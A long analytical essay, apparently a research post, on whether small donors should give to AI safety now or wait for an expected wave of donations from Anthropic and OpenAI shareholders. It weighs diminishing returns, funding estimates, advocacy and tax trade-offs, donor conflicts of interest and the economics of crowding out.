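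The new money will also come from thousands of employees instead of one man, so one person's scandal or change of heart can't stop all of it. But most of these employees hold the same stock and work for the same company, and many know one another, so they could all lose money or change their priorities together.

### A small donor who has given everything

A donor who gives all their savings early has nothing left for a shortage like the one after FTX collapsed. Suppose someone has $60,000 set aside for charity and η = 1. If they wait, the windfall arrives and funding rises tenfold, their money will do only as much good as $6,000 given today, a loss equivalent to $54,000 in today's donations. If an AI crash halves funding instead, the money they held will do as much good as $120,000 given today, so giving early would have lost the equivalent of $60,000.

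The two losses are nearly equal, so giving early is better if the chance of the windfall is above about 53%. If success would only double funding, that threshold rises to about 67%. These figures leave out investment returns and assume that a failed windfall would halve existing funding. If funding instead stayed flat after a failure, giving early would be better at any probability, again before returns.

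The financial evidence supports a fairly high chance that large sums will reach charities of some kind. The evidence that they will arrive in 2027 is much weaker, and the chance that they will reach the work a particular donor supports is lower still. If a donor puts that last chance close to 53%, a dollar given now does about as much good on average as one held back, so giving half now and keeping half loses little. If the donor puts it at 80%, a dollar given now would do about twice as much good, so keeping half in case the large sums don't arrive loses more.

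Donors who give from a salary have some protection, because they can give again next year. Kaufman named Anthropic's failure as one way his argument could go wrong. If it happens, he can still donate from future pay, but he can't get back the $72,000 he has already taken from savings. A donor who works in technology could also lose their job in the crash that stops the windfall. They need to keep enough for living costs, whatever the early-giving ratio, because a charity won't return a gift if they fall on hard times.

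Donors who have already given everything can still affect how much good their gift does if the shares crash. They can let the charity keep part of the money in reserve, though that part will do less good if the windfall comes. They can also choose work that will be finished before summer, because a completed study or a trained researcher will still be valuable if the shares collapse, while a half-built organisation may not be.

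## How much would reach AI safety, and which kinds of work?

The windfall makes an early gift more valuable only if some of the money goes to the work the donor supports. Kaufman listed this among his doubts in December 2025, because Anthropic's staff might not want to fund the same things he does. The share price is public, but there is no public survey of what the staff or the founders intend to fund, so every estimate of how much would reach AI safety is based on a guess.

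### The estimates and their inputs

Two of the four estimates are detailed enough to check. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up the money that new donors might want to spend each year on all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model to estimate how much could reach AI safety alone. The other two are rough guesses from online discussions, one made early in the debate and one in mid-2026.

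| Estimate | Money it counts | Main assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early guess | Gifts from Anthropic's staff to all causes | Very few people give away half of what they have | $250 million to $1 billion in total |
| Ransohoff, main case | OpenAI Foundation ($220 billion), Anthropic's founders ($90 billion) and staff ($60 billion), for all causes | Donors spend 10% a year | $37 billion a year |
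| Ransohoff, high case | The same pools at twice the value | Donors spend 15% a year | About $100 billion a year |
| Chuzeville, base case | OpenAI Foundation ($221.5 billion) and Anthropic's founders ($78.3 billion), for AI safety only | Most of the money goes to other causes or stays invested | $6.8 billion a year from 2028 |
| Mid-2026 guess | All Anthropic shares, for good AI safety work only | About a fifth of pledged stock goes to such work | 7% of the company |

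The early guess is already out of date. The person who made it recalled that people who earn money to give to charity typically donate only about 5% of their income. But Anthropic had matched staff pledges of up to half their equity grants, often made years before the shares were worth much. In February 2026, staff DAFs sold $250 million of shares, which alone reaches the bottom of the range.

Another early estimate was too low, mainly because Anthropic grew. It used a $60 billion valuation and assumed that founders and staff owned 30% of the company, that half of this had vested, and that a fifth of them would give away a fifth of their shares over four years. That comes to $90 million a year before any matching donations. The listing valued Anthropic at 25 times as much, so the other assumptions now give $2.25 billion a year.

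Ransohoff's main case has held up better, partly by luck. She assumed that the founders owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, but they own a smaller share of a more valuable company. Using the listing values for the founders' pledge, the staff pledges and the match raises her total only from $370 billion to about $400 billion, and her yearly figure from $37 billion to $40 billion.

More than half of that depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which would have to spend $22 billion a year. It has recently approved grants at about $1.5 billion a year. Without the foundation, her estimate would be about $18 billion a year for all causes. She also warns that donors won't spend the money unless they find enough projects they like.

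In Chuzeville's model, yearly funding for AI safety jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays flat until 2035. The field can use only $920 million of the 2028 money well, and it can't use a full year's funding well until 2033. By then, about $20 billion has been held for later or put to other uses.

The model's estimate of how much money the field can use looks too low. AI safety nonprofits are already expected to receive about $1.6 billion this year, more than the model's limit for 2028. Part of the gap is because Chuzeville counts only "strict" AI safety. But he puts that at $220 million in 2025, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training. Measured against $1.6 billion, the funding projected for 2028 is a fourfold rise, not the 31-fold rise given in the model.

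The model's main result also leaves out donations from Anthropic's staff, whose money should arrive first. It includes $3.17 billion a year for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation, about twice what the foundation now approves for all causes. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario and invites people to change the inputs. The most useful changes would be to add the staff's donations and lower the foundation's figure.

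### Redoing the 7% guess with listing data

The mid-2026 guess splits Anthropic's owners into founders, staff and outside investors. It multiplies each group's stake by the fraction that will pay for good AI safety work:

10% × 17% + 25% × 14% + 65% × 5% × 70% = 7.5%

The founders own 10% and put 17% of it into such work. The staff own about 25% and put in 14% of their share. Outside investors own the other 65%, and 5% of that belongs to AI safety philanthropists, who spend 70% of it well. The person who made the guess rounded the total down to 7% and asked readers not to defer to it. At the listing value of $1.5 trillion, 7% is $105 billion.

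The listing data mostly change the staff's part. The guess assumed that staff had pledged 65% of their stake, or about 16% of the company. TechCrunch's estimates of the staff pledges and the match add up to about 4.4% of the company. The founders' stake is about 9.4% after the company issued new shares in the listing.

The guess amounts to just over 21% of pledged stock for both founders and staff. The founders have promised 80% of their shares, and the guess is 17% of all their shares. For staff, the corresponding figures are 65% and 14%. The last column below is a new calculation that uses these fractions with the stakes from the listing.

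| Owners | Part of the company reaching good AI safety work, original guess | The same fractions with listing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 1.7% | $24 billion |
| Staff, including the match | 3.5% | $14 billion |
| Outside investors | 2.3% | $34 billion |
| Total | 7.5% | $72 billion |

The new total is about 4.8% of the company. At the 3 December share price of $119.68, it would be worth $104 billion, so the price rise since the listing has made up for the smaller staff pledges.

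The two staff figures may not measure the same thing. The guess may include gifts that employees intend to make but haven't pledged, while TechCrunch estimated only the pledges and the match. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic says that its Public Benefit Fund and all earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares. The fund is 5% and the founders' pledge about 8%, which leaves up to 7% for the staff and the match, so a staff figure of 16% doesn't fit. If 7% is right, the total for AI safety rises to about $81 billion.

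The investors' part is the largest and the least certain. It implies that AI safety philanthropists hold about $49 billion of Anthropic stock, but neither Tallinn nor the nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's shares has published a figure. If these philanthropists own 2% of the investors' shares instead of 5%, the total drops from $72 billion to $52 billion. The total leaves out the Public Benefit Fund because Anthropic has mentioned other uses for it.

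For a small donor, the $38 billion from founders and staff matters most, because some of the investors' money already reaches the field through existing funders. If the founders and staff spend 5% of it a year, AI safety would get another $1.9 billion a year, slightly more than doubling its present funding. At 10%, funding would more than triple.

The staff's $14 billion comes first. If their DAFs pay out a quarter of it in the first year, as American DAFs do on average, they would give about $3.6 billion. At 5%, they would give $700 million. Either sum would be a large change for a field of this size, but far smaller than the tenfold rise in Kaufman's example.

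### Would a fifth of the pledges go to AI safety?

People who expect a high fraction point to the early staff, who hold most of the matched stock and had closer ties to effective altruism than recent hires have. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, an Anthropic philosopher, have publicly promised at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

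But thirty people are less than 1% of Anthropic's current staff, and many effective altruists put other causes first. GiveWell, which guided Dario Amodei's early giving, recommends charities that work on malaria and child health. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work has influenced many of these donors, told Pollard that the money was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty.

Charities in other fields have also prepared for this money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment for a supply chain of cheap mobile phones, because people need a phone to receive its payments. Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expects much more money for this kind of work. A busy engineer with $10 million to give away this summer could send it all to GiveDirectly in an afternoon, but few AI safety groups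 could use that much at once.

The word "good" limits the guess to money that its author expects donors to spend well, so the total that donors themselves would describe as AI safety could be more than a fifth. Someone else in the discussion expected most of the donations to pay for inoffensive research that AI companies already do. A small donor who values that research should expect plenty of new money for it, while one who agrees with the critic should expect much less for the work they care about.

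Donor advisers could push the new money towards groups that already have funding. Coefficient Giving offers funds for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project provide similar services. If Anthropic and OpenAI staff leave the choice to these advisers, most of their gifts will probably go to work similar to what Coefficient Giving already funds.

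Staff who choose for themselves where to give could fill some of the gaps left by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. By early 2025 it had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, some organisations tied to the LessWrong community, and research on digital minds. Anthropic's employees have no such restrictions, and some of them work on the welfare of AI systems. A small field like digital minds could grow several times over if a handful of them donated to it.

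### Advocacy and the charity match

Anthropic matches gifts only to 501(c)(3) charities, which can do some lobbying but cannot take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no tax deduction.

An early employee who gives to an advocacy group when they could still get the three-for-one match must think a dollar there does more than four times as much good as a dollar to a charity that qualifies for the match. Under the newer one-for-one match, they must think it does more than twice as much good.

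The match has a limit, so it doesn't determine what employees do with the rest of their wealth. An early engineer who has pledged half of their grant still owns the other half, which Anthropic won't match whatever the engineer does with it. If the engineer gives those shares to advocacy, they lose only the tax deduction.

Other large holders have less freedom to fund 501(c)(4)s. Private foundations have to follow extra rules when they do, and most avoid it. Most DAFs won't fund them either. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying with its Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation seems unlikely to support such groups.

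In February 2026, Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, thought that political gifts and gifts to 501(c)(4) groups might become relatively more valuable as charitable money grew, because so much of the new money couldn't go to them. He added that some advocacy groups may not want Coefficient Giving to supply most of their income. His advice is more about where to give than when, because a gift in 2028 to a group the windfall can't reach will do about as much good as a gift today.

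One donor adviser went further in spring 2026 and urged individuals to stop donating to AI safety research. FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit, had recently raised more than $30 million, and MATS had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's 501(c)(4) arm, which the adviser considered the biggest such group in the field, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying.

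That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets one group against a whole industry, and companies lobby on many issues that have little to do with safety. The adviser also found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving had featured for 2025. A reader named five more, but the adviser replied, correctly, that those went to 501(c)(3) organisations, which can't do much direct lobbying.

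Another reader thought legal category was the wrong way to divide the groups. Several groups that campaign on AI risk, including PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are 501(c)(3) charities. Employees can give them matched shares, so if these groups stay poor, it will be because donors disagree with them. The same reader believed nearly all advocacy on catastrophic AI risk was short of money, whatever its tax status.

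Others had made a similar case before the windfall was expected. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), by a small donor who had studied the field, rates policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, the American advocacy group CAIP closed partly because of its own mistakes, such as bad hiring, and partly because funders favoured research and held advocacy to too high a standard. This account is sympathetic to CAIP, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each cause contributed.

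Advocacy that fits Anthropic's policy aims has been less short of money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, about 130 times what the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm spent on lobbying in 2025. Anthropic says it supports tighter export controls on advanced chips, and describes the donation as one way to draw attention to the policy debate. Groups with similar aims may well attract gifts from Anthropic's staff too.

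Small donors can't fund every neglected group. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk that AI could cause human extinction, has accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more. By contrast, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, a forum thread from October 2025, mentions a group that was keen to have individual donors at any amount, to show that it had broad support.

### What the lost deduction costs

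A donor can compare the two kinds of gift by what each costs after tax. Take someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3):

- Since 2026, the first 0.5% of income given to charity earns no deduction. Here that is $25,000, which leaves $975,000 to deduct.
- The deduction saves at most 35% in federal tax, or $341,250.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

For the same cost, this donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). That is better if a dollar given to advocacy does more than about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity.

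The threshold is lower for most small donors. Someone with an income of $200,000 who itemises deductions, pays a top rate of 24% and gives $20,000 saves $4,560 in tax, so advocacy needs to do only 1.3 times as much good. A donor who gives less than 0.5% of their income can't deduct either gift. State taxes and gifts of shares that have gone up a lot can raise these thresholds.

So tax is a fairly weak reason for someone who works at neither company to avoid funding advocacy. For an early Anthropic employee who still has matching available, the threshold is more than four. Small donors are therefore better placed than many of the new donors to pay for lobbying.

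### Political candidates

For the 2025–26 elections, US law let one person give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together. The limit is the same however rich the donor is, so one rich donor can't replace a thousand small ones.

But Anthropic has thousands of well-paid employees, and the cap doesn't stop each of them from giving. If 500 of them each gave a candidate $7,000, the campaign would receive $3.5 million. Transformer reported that by March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians who favour AI safety rules, including Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator.

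The cap also doesn't apply to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Meta planned to put $65 million into super PACs this year to elect state officials friendly to AI. The windfall could therefore greatly reduce the value of a small gift to a super PAC, while a gift directly to a candidate would lose less of its value.

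One person who advises donors on politics estimates that the best political gifts do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. This is a personal judgement and depends on which candidates are running. Political gifts have drawbacks that charitable ones don't. Only US citizens and permanent residents can make them, the donor's name becomes public, and opponents can attack a candidate for taking AI money.

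Anschell and others wrote before the 2026 midterm elections, which are now over. The next regular congressional elections are in November 2028, long after most of Anthropic's staff can sell their shares, and few donors can know yet which candidates will need help. A donor who wants to support politicians directly should probably hold that money until it is clearer who is running in 2028, although special elections and state races may come sooner.

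### Would Anthropic's staff pay their employer's critics?

Many people in the field doubt that money from AI shares will go to groups that want to stop or slow AI companies. Transformer describes PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI as unlikely to receive much of it, and quotes a forum user who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

Part of this is financial. A donor who keeps half of their Anthropic shares would lose a lot of money if governments halted advanced AI development. Selling the shares would remove that conflict, but it wouldn't change the donor's beliefs. Most people who thought building such systems was indefensible wouldn't have joined Anthropic. Even a fair-minded employee may conclude that technical research does more good than a campaign to shut down their employer.

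Recipients can also censor themselves without any donor asking. A research group that hopes for $5 million next summer has a reason to leave harsh criticism of Anthropic out of this month's report. A grantmaker may avoid recommending a pause campaign to one client for fear of annoying another who works at a lab. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because people rarely disclose criticism they decided not to publish.

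Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. That view is reasonable for someone who thinks companies won't accept being slowed down, and a donor who thinks so would probably fund work of that kind. Karnofsky has also acknowledged that Anthropic's staff could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims.

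Others think the sceptics go too far. Anthropic has said publicly that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and that it would expect to do so if its rivals verifiably did the same. A donor who takes that statement seriously could fund research on how countries would verify a pause. Critics reply that Anthropic has kept racing, and see the statement as a way to placate people worried about safety. Both sides could be right about different donors. An employee may gladly fund work on verification and still refuse to fund a protest outside the office.

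Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he trusts Anthropic's staff to honour most of their pledges. He would like them to spend the money on improving their own industry, which they understand better than global poverty. He also warned that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable to someone.

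One useful precedent is Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is one of the few large funders that have supported advocacy on catastrophic AI risk. So owning Anthropic shares doesn't prevent a person from paying for this work. But Tallinn was worried about AI long before he invested, and unlike Anthropic employees, he doesn't have to face colleagues at the company.

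A few dissenting employees could also be enough to fund groups that want a pause. About 2,650 employees take part in the donation programme, and their pledges and the match average $25 million per person at the listing price. If one employee in a hundred gave a tenth of that to these groups, they would receive about $66 million. The true figure could be far lower, because most participants have much less than the average. But groups this small don't need broad support among the staff, so a donor shouldn't assume that they will get none of the windfall.

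Relations between Anthropic and its critics have worsened. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Employees who feel attacked by a campaign group are unlikely to give it money in the summer.

### Groups that turn the money down

Some organisations limit whose money they will accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it usually applies stricter limits and has refused donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no money from companies that develop frontier AI and currently accepts no personal gifts from their employees.

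Other groups are more open. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer looked in March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of those companies.

METR in particular has good reason to be strict. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that AI companies pay for independent reviews and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. A reviewer that depended on Anthropic's employees for half its budget might technically meet that requirement, but few outsiders would trust its reports. A forum user warned that critics could portray groups funded this way as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders.

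Groups with these policies can still benefit indirectly from the windfall. If staff money pays for most technical research, Coefficient Giving can move some of its own money to METR or journalism. Staff could also give through a pooled fund, which makes the source harder to trace. A policy that names only direct gifts allows this, so a group that wants to protect its independence also needs to ask its funders where their money comes from. It could publish the fraction of its income that comes from people with large AI holdings, as some effective altruists have proposed.

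### Which gifts should come early?

The case for giving sooner depends on how likely the new donors are to fund the same work. Suppose a donor can give now or hold the money for six months and earn 3.4%. Suppose also that the new donors would double the work's funding if they supported it, and that η = 1, so doubling the funding halves the good an extra dollar does. If there is an 80% chance that they will fund the work, a dollar given now does about 1.6 times as much good as one held. At 20%, the ratio is 1.07. If they certainly won't fund it, the ratio is 0.97, so waiting is slightly better.

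| Recipient | Are the new donors likely to fund it? | Case for giving before the windfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New technical or training groups that can hire now | Yes, once they have a record | Strong |
| Established technical groups with large grants | Yes | Weak, because many already have the money they can use |
| Research on digital minds and other work that Good Ventures dropped | Fairly likely, from a few interested donors | Strong for groups that can use money now |
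| 501(c)(3) policy research | Likely if it is acceptable to the AI companies | Fairly strong |
| 501(c)(4) groups that share Anthropic's policy aims | Possibly, with unmatched money | Moderate |
| Groups that want a pause or attack the labs | Unlikely, though a few donors could change that | Weak |
| Groups that refuse money linked to the labs | Not directly | Weak, and possibly reversed |
| Candidates for Congress in 2028 | Yes, but under the same cap as everyone else | Reversed for now |

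The chances behind this table are judgements, and a donor who knows Anthropic's staff may reasonably change them. For example, a donor who has heard several employees say they plan to fund a particular pause group should treat that group more like the technical groups at the top of the table.

The case for giving can be strong even when the case for giving early is weak. Someone who thinks a pause is the best hope should support the groups that campaign for one, and the windfall would do little to reduce what their donation achieves, whether they give this month or next year. They may still have good reasons to hurry, such as a bill before Congress or a group about to run out of cash. A donor who mainly worries that the windfall will make their money less useful can also fund neglected work like this, instead of rushing to fund research before much richer donors do.

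Waiting to give could even be better for groups that refuse lab money. If many evaluators and newsrooms come to depend on gifts from AI company employees, the few that don't will be more valuable as a check on the others but will have to compete with richer rivals for staff. A donor with no ties to the labs could then be one of the few people able to help them. METR or Tarbell may need money sooner, so it makes sense to ask about their reserves before deciding to wait.

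## How far would the new money crowd out later small gifts?

Even if the new donors fund the same work as a small donor, giving early is better only to the extent that their money makes later gifts less useful. People call this crowding out, but the term covers three different effects:

- Displacement: a large donor would have paid for the work anyway, so a small gift frees the large donor's money for something else.
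- Dilution: the gift joins a much bigger budget, where each extra dollar does less.
- Withdrawal: small donors give less, because they feel unneeded or because charities stop asking them.

The early-giving ratio measures dilution through η, its parameter for diminishing returns. Displacement can change the result greatly, depending on what the large donor does with the freed money. Withdrawal makes the remaining donors' gifts slightly more valuable, because the donors who drop out leave more good work to fund.

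### Would small donors stop giving?

Economists have mostly studied withdrawal, usually by asking whether government grants reduce private donations. In the simplest model, a donor cares only about what they spend on themselves and the total a charity receives. Suppose such a donor gives $4,000 a year, and a stranger then gives the same charity $1,000. The donor is now in the same position as if their income had risen by $1,000. If they would give the charity 2% of any extra income, they want it to end up with only $20 more, so they cut their own gift by $980.

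In 1983 Peter Warr used this model to show that moving income from one donor to another leaves a charity's total funding unchanged. The donor who loses $100 gives $100 less, and the donor who gains it gives $100 more. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a more general version in 1986, which holds if nobody loses more than they were giving. By the same logic, if a government taxes donors and passes the money to their charity, the donors cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. Total funding rises only if the tax also falls on people who weren't giving.

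The windfall isn't taken from small donors, so this neutrality result doesn't imply that total funding will stay the same. But the model does imply that small donors should withdraw almost completely, and that prediction fits real behaviour badly. James Andreoni showed in 1988 that in a large population of donors who behave as the model assumes, almost nobody but the richest would give. In reality, millions of people with ordinary incomes do. Andreoni later explained this by "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from their own giving. A stranger's gift can't replace that satisfaction, so it crowds out only part of their own giving.

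Kaufman doesn't quite fit either model. He had been giving away half his income for years before anyone expected the windfall, so new money for AI safety would probably lead him to support another cause rather than spend more on himself. If many donors are like him, AI safety could lose most of their gifts without any fall in total charitable giving.

### Experiments and surveys

In 2011, Andreoni and Abigail Payne tested the theory on a panel of more than 8,000 American charities. They used statistical methods to correct for the possibility that charities that do good work attract both government grants and private donations. They found that a dollar of grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Donors hardly reacted to the grants, and almost all of the fall came from charities cutting back their fundraising.

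The 75% figure is probably far too high for AI safety, because most groups have few small donations to lose. If a group receives $9 million from Coefficient Giving and $300,000 from individuals, its individual donations can fall by at most $300,000. But any fall could easily have the same cause. A group that has just received a large two-year grant has less reason to write to small donors, so people who wait for an appeal may never get one.

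A large gift can also attract others. In a field experiment published in 2002, John List and David Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households in Florida to raise money for computers at a university research centre. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and told each group that the centre had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the $3,000 it needed for a computer. Raising this share from 10% to 67% increased donations almost sixfold. A promise to refund donors if the appeal fell short increased donations by 20%.

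That result applies better to a new AI safety group than to the field as a whole. A group that needs $150,000 to hire someone and has already raised $100,000 can show donors a gap they could close, but the windfall doesn't give donors a similar target. The experiment also didn't measure whether people gave less to other charities afterwards.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organisation, spent three years following nonprofits that had received gifts from the billionaire MacKenzie Scott. The median gift was $5 million, with no restrictions on its use. Most of the leaders it surveyed didn't report losing other funders, and some said the gift had helped them raise more. These findings rely on the recipients' own accounts. Scott also usually made one large gift to an established organisation. If Anthropic's staff instead give every year, other donors will have more reason to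 feel unneeded.

If small donors stopped giving, the early-giving ratio would barely change. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of the field's main funders, puts their combined giving this year at about $1.8 billion. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both accept donations from the public, account for roughly $9 million of that, or 0.5%. The true share of small donations is higher because many people give directly to charities, but losing them would still change the total little. Losing small donors could matter much more to a group that wants many supporters so that it doesn't depend on one funder.

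### GiveWell and the giver's dilemma

GiveWell faced displacement a decade ago, after Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had become the largest donor to GiveWell's recommended charities. In 2014 GiveWell described the "giver's dilemma". Alice and Bob both like a charity that can use a certain sum, and either would give all of it. If Alice finds out that Bob plans to give, her best move is to spend her money elsewhere. Bob can reason the same way, so each has a motive to wait or to hide their plans.

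A person with $5,000 to give was in Alice's position. If Good Ventures always filled the charity's remaining funding gap, the $5,000 would save the foundation $5,000 and leave the charity's budget unchanged. If the foundation instead met the charity's whole need at the start of the year, small donors would have nothing left to fund.

In 2015 GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures cover only part of the top charities' needs, an approach it called splitting. Under this approach, other people's gifts added to the charities' budgets, because the foundation wouldn't cut its share in response. The amount GiveWell tracked from donors other than Good Ventures rose from roughly $8 million in 2013 to roughly $40 million in 2015. GiveWell was also becoming better known in those years, so the increase doesn't show that the foundation's money attracted theirs.

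The blogger Ben Hoffman objected that Good Ventures could easily have afforded to fill the charities' funding gaps. If the charities really saved lives so cheaply, he argued, it was hard to justify leaving them short. GiveWell replied that Good Ventures could do as much good with the money later. The choice therefore depended on how much good the foundation's last dollar would do, which nobody could observe.

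Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, reasoned about his own giving much as Kaufman did nine years later. In GiveWell's *Front-loading my personal giving this year* (December 2016), he planned to give two years' worth of donations at once and skip the next year, mainly because he worried that tax changes would make later gifts less deductible. But he also knew of people who saw opportunities that didn't suit Good Ventures, and he expected those opportunities to get weaker, if anything, as more donors arrived.

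Good Ventures' giving no longer follows a fixed split. Coefficient Giving, which advises the foundation, now tries to match GiveWell's bar, the least good a dollar must do for a grant to be approved. On that basis, it set aside $175 million in December 2025 for GiveWell's 2026 recommendations, and GiveWell assured other donors that GiveWell could still use their money well. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion.

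In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a forum discussion, one person said the gift covered most or all of what GiveWell expected to grant in 2026, so its other donors could fund something else and return later. Another replied that this wrongly treated GiveWell's total as fixed. The total has grown. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) reports $418 million of grants in 2025 and more than $400 million in the first half of 2026, and GiveWell expects its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

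But money is being granted more slowly than it is pledged. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that by 30 November Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants this year, worth about $373 million. A donor who adds to that fund in December may only increase the amount not yet assigned to a project.

The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* advises people who give thousands of dollars to carry on, because GiveWell's weakest grants are still very good. It advises people who give millions to help other organisations prepare for next year's money. The author discloses running a fund that would benefit from the second piece of advice. The distinction between small and large gifts is less useful for AI safety, because even a few thousand dollars can get a small project started.

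### The 2021 argument over small donations

In 2021, when FTX and Facebook money made effective altruism look rich, Benjamin Todd argued that small donors could still do a lot of good. A pseudonymous blogger replied that any project Open Philanthropy had turned down was probably weak, and that any it had funded didn't need more money.

They disagreed largely about what a large funder does with money that a small gift frees. Todd thought Open Philanthropy would spend it on another project in the same field that was only slightly worse. The critic thought it more likely that the funder already paid for every good project it had time to examine. If so, the freed money would go unspent. Todd himself had estimated that donors were spending only about 1% of their available capital each year.

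Todd answered with an example. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on a problem produces 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion produces 100, and the next $100 billion produces 10. Donors with $10 billion can fund all of the first group and most of the second. Their average dollar does 190 units of good, but another $1 million from small donors does 100 per dollar, because only the weaker projects are left. If a second large donor arrives with $10 billion, the next small gift does only 10 per dollar.

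The tenfold fall is partly due to the round numbers, because the extra money happens to cross from one group of projects to the next. Over the whole range, value falls tenfold when the money increases tenfold, as it does when η = 1.

Another part of Todd's model weakens the case for giving early. He imagined a large donor who plans to spend $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors who have another $1 billion between them. If the small donors give all of it in the first year, the large donor's best response is to spend only $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. Total spending is then $1.1 billion every year, the same as if the small donors had spread their gifts evenly over the ten years.

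Coefficient Giving is unlikely to do this precisely. It can't track every small gift, and staff time limits its grants at least as much as money does. But the shortage of grantmakers described in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* creates a similar problem. If a small gift lets Coefficient Giving give less to a group it already funds, the money it saves may go unspent until after the windfall. Part of the early gift would then have the same effect as a gift made later.

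Suppose 60% of an early gift displaces Coefficient Giving's money, and the windfall halves the value of a dollar. The early gift then does 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 times as much good as it would without displacement. A dollar held until later does 0.5 times as much, so the early-giving ratio is 1.4 instead of 2. If the whole gift displaces Coefficient Giving's money, the ratio is 1.

Displacement can be harmless when small donors trust the large funder whose money they free up, because they can expect that money to go to something they would also like. Tristan Cook, who modelled how fast AI safety funders should spend, mainly recommends that small donors enter a lottery whose winner decides where the pooled money goes. His second suggestion is to give deliberately alongside a large funder they trust. But he makes an exception for donors who disagree with the funder, and thinks small gifts may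 do more good when they don't displace a funder that spends too slowly. Donors who want to give before the windfall arrives have this kind of disagreement about timing.

Open Philanthropy tends to avoid paying more than half of a group's budget, so a small gift could let it give more instead of being displaced by its money, as happened with 80,000 Hours in 2017. A donor can ask the charity whether its main grant has such a limit. If it does, and the grant would otherwise be larger, an early gift could bring in an equal amount from the large funder.

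### How quickly does the next dollar lose value?

The best recent evidence on dilution comes from global health, where funders publish their bars, meaning how much good a grant must do per dollar to be funded. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced that it would halve its bar. Until July, each dollar had to do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and now it has to do as much as giving about $1,000. GiveWell had already lowered its bar this year from eight times its benchmark to six times.

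GiveWell's figures give a rough estimate of 0.33 for η. Its bar has fallen by a quarter, and its grants will be 2.4 times as large if they rise from $418 million to $1 billion. The true value may be higher, because GiveWell lowered its bar before it received the $1 billion. If it eventually has to go as low as Coefficient Giving's new bar, which is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, η is about 0.66. At these values, a doubling of funding gives an early-giving ratio of 1.3 to 1.6, instead of 2.

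The value of extra money probably falls faster in AI safety than in programmes like mosquito net distribution. A net programme can often expand to another district, while a research group has to find people with rare skills. Coefficient Giving similarly says of its own health work that direct delivery scales more easily than advocacy or scientific research.

Some evidence points the other way. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. One of its grantmakers has written that as the team roughly tripled its staff and its grants, the good done per dollar stayed about the same, even for the weakest grants. Taken literally, that means η is zero. But the team was judging its own work, and it started from what the letter calls a slow year, so it may have been catching up on good projects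 it should have funded earlier.

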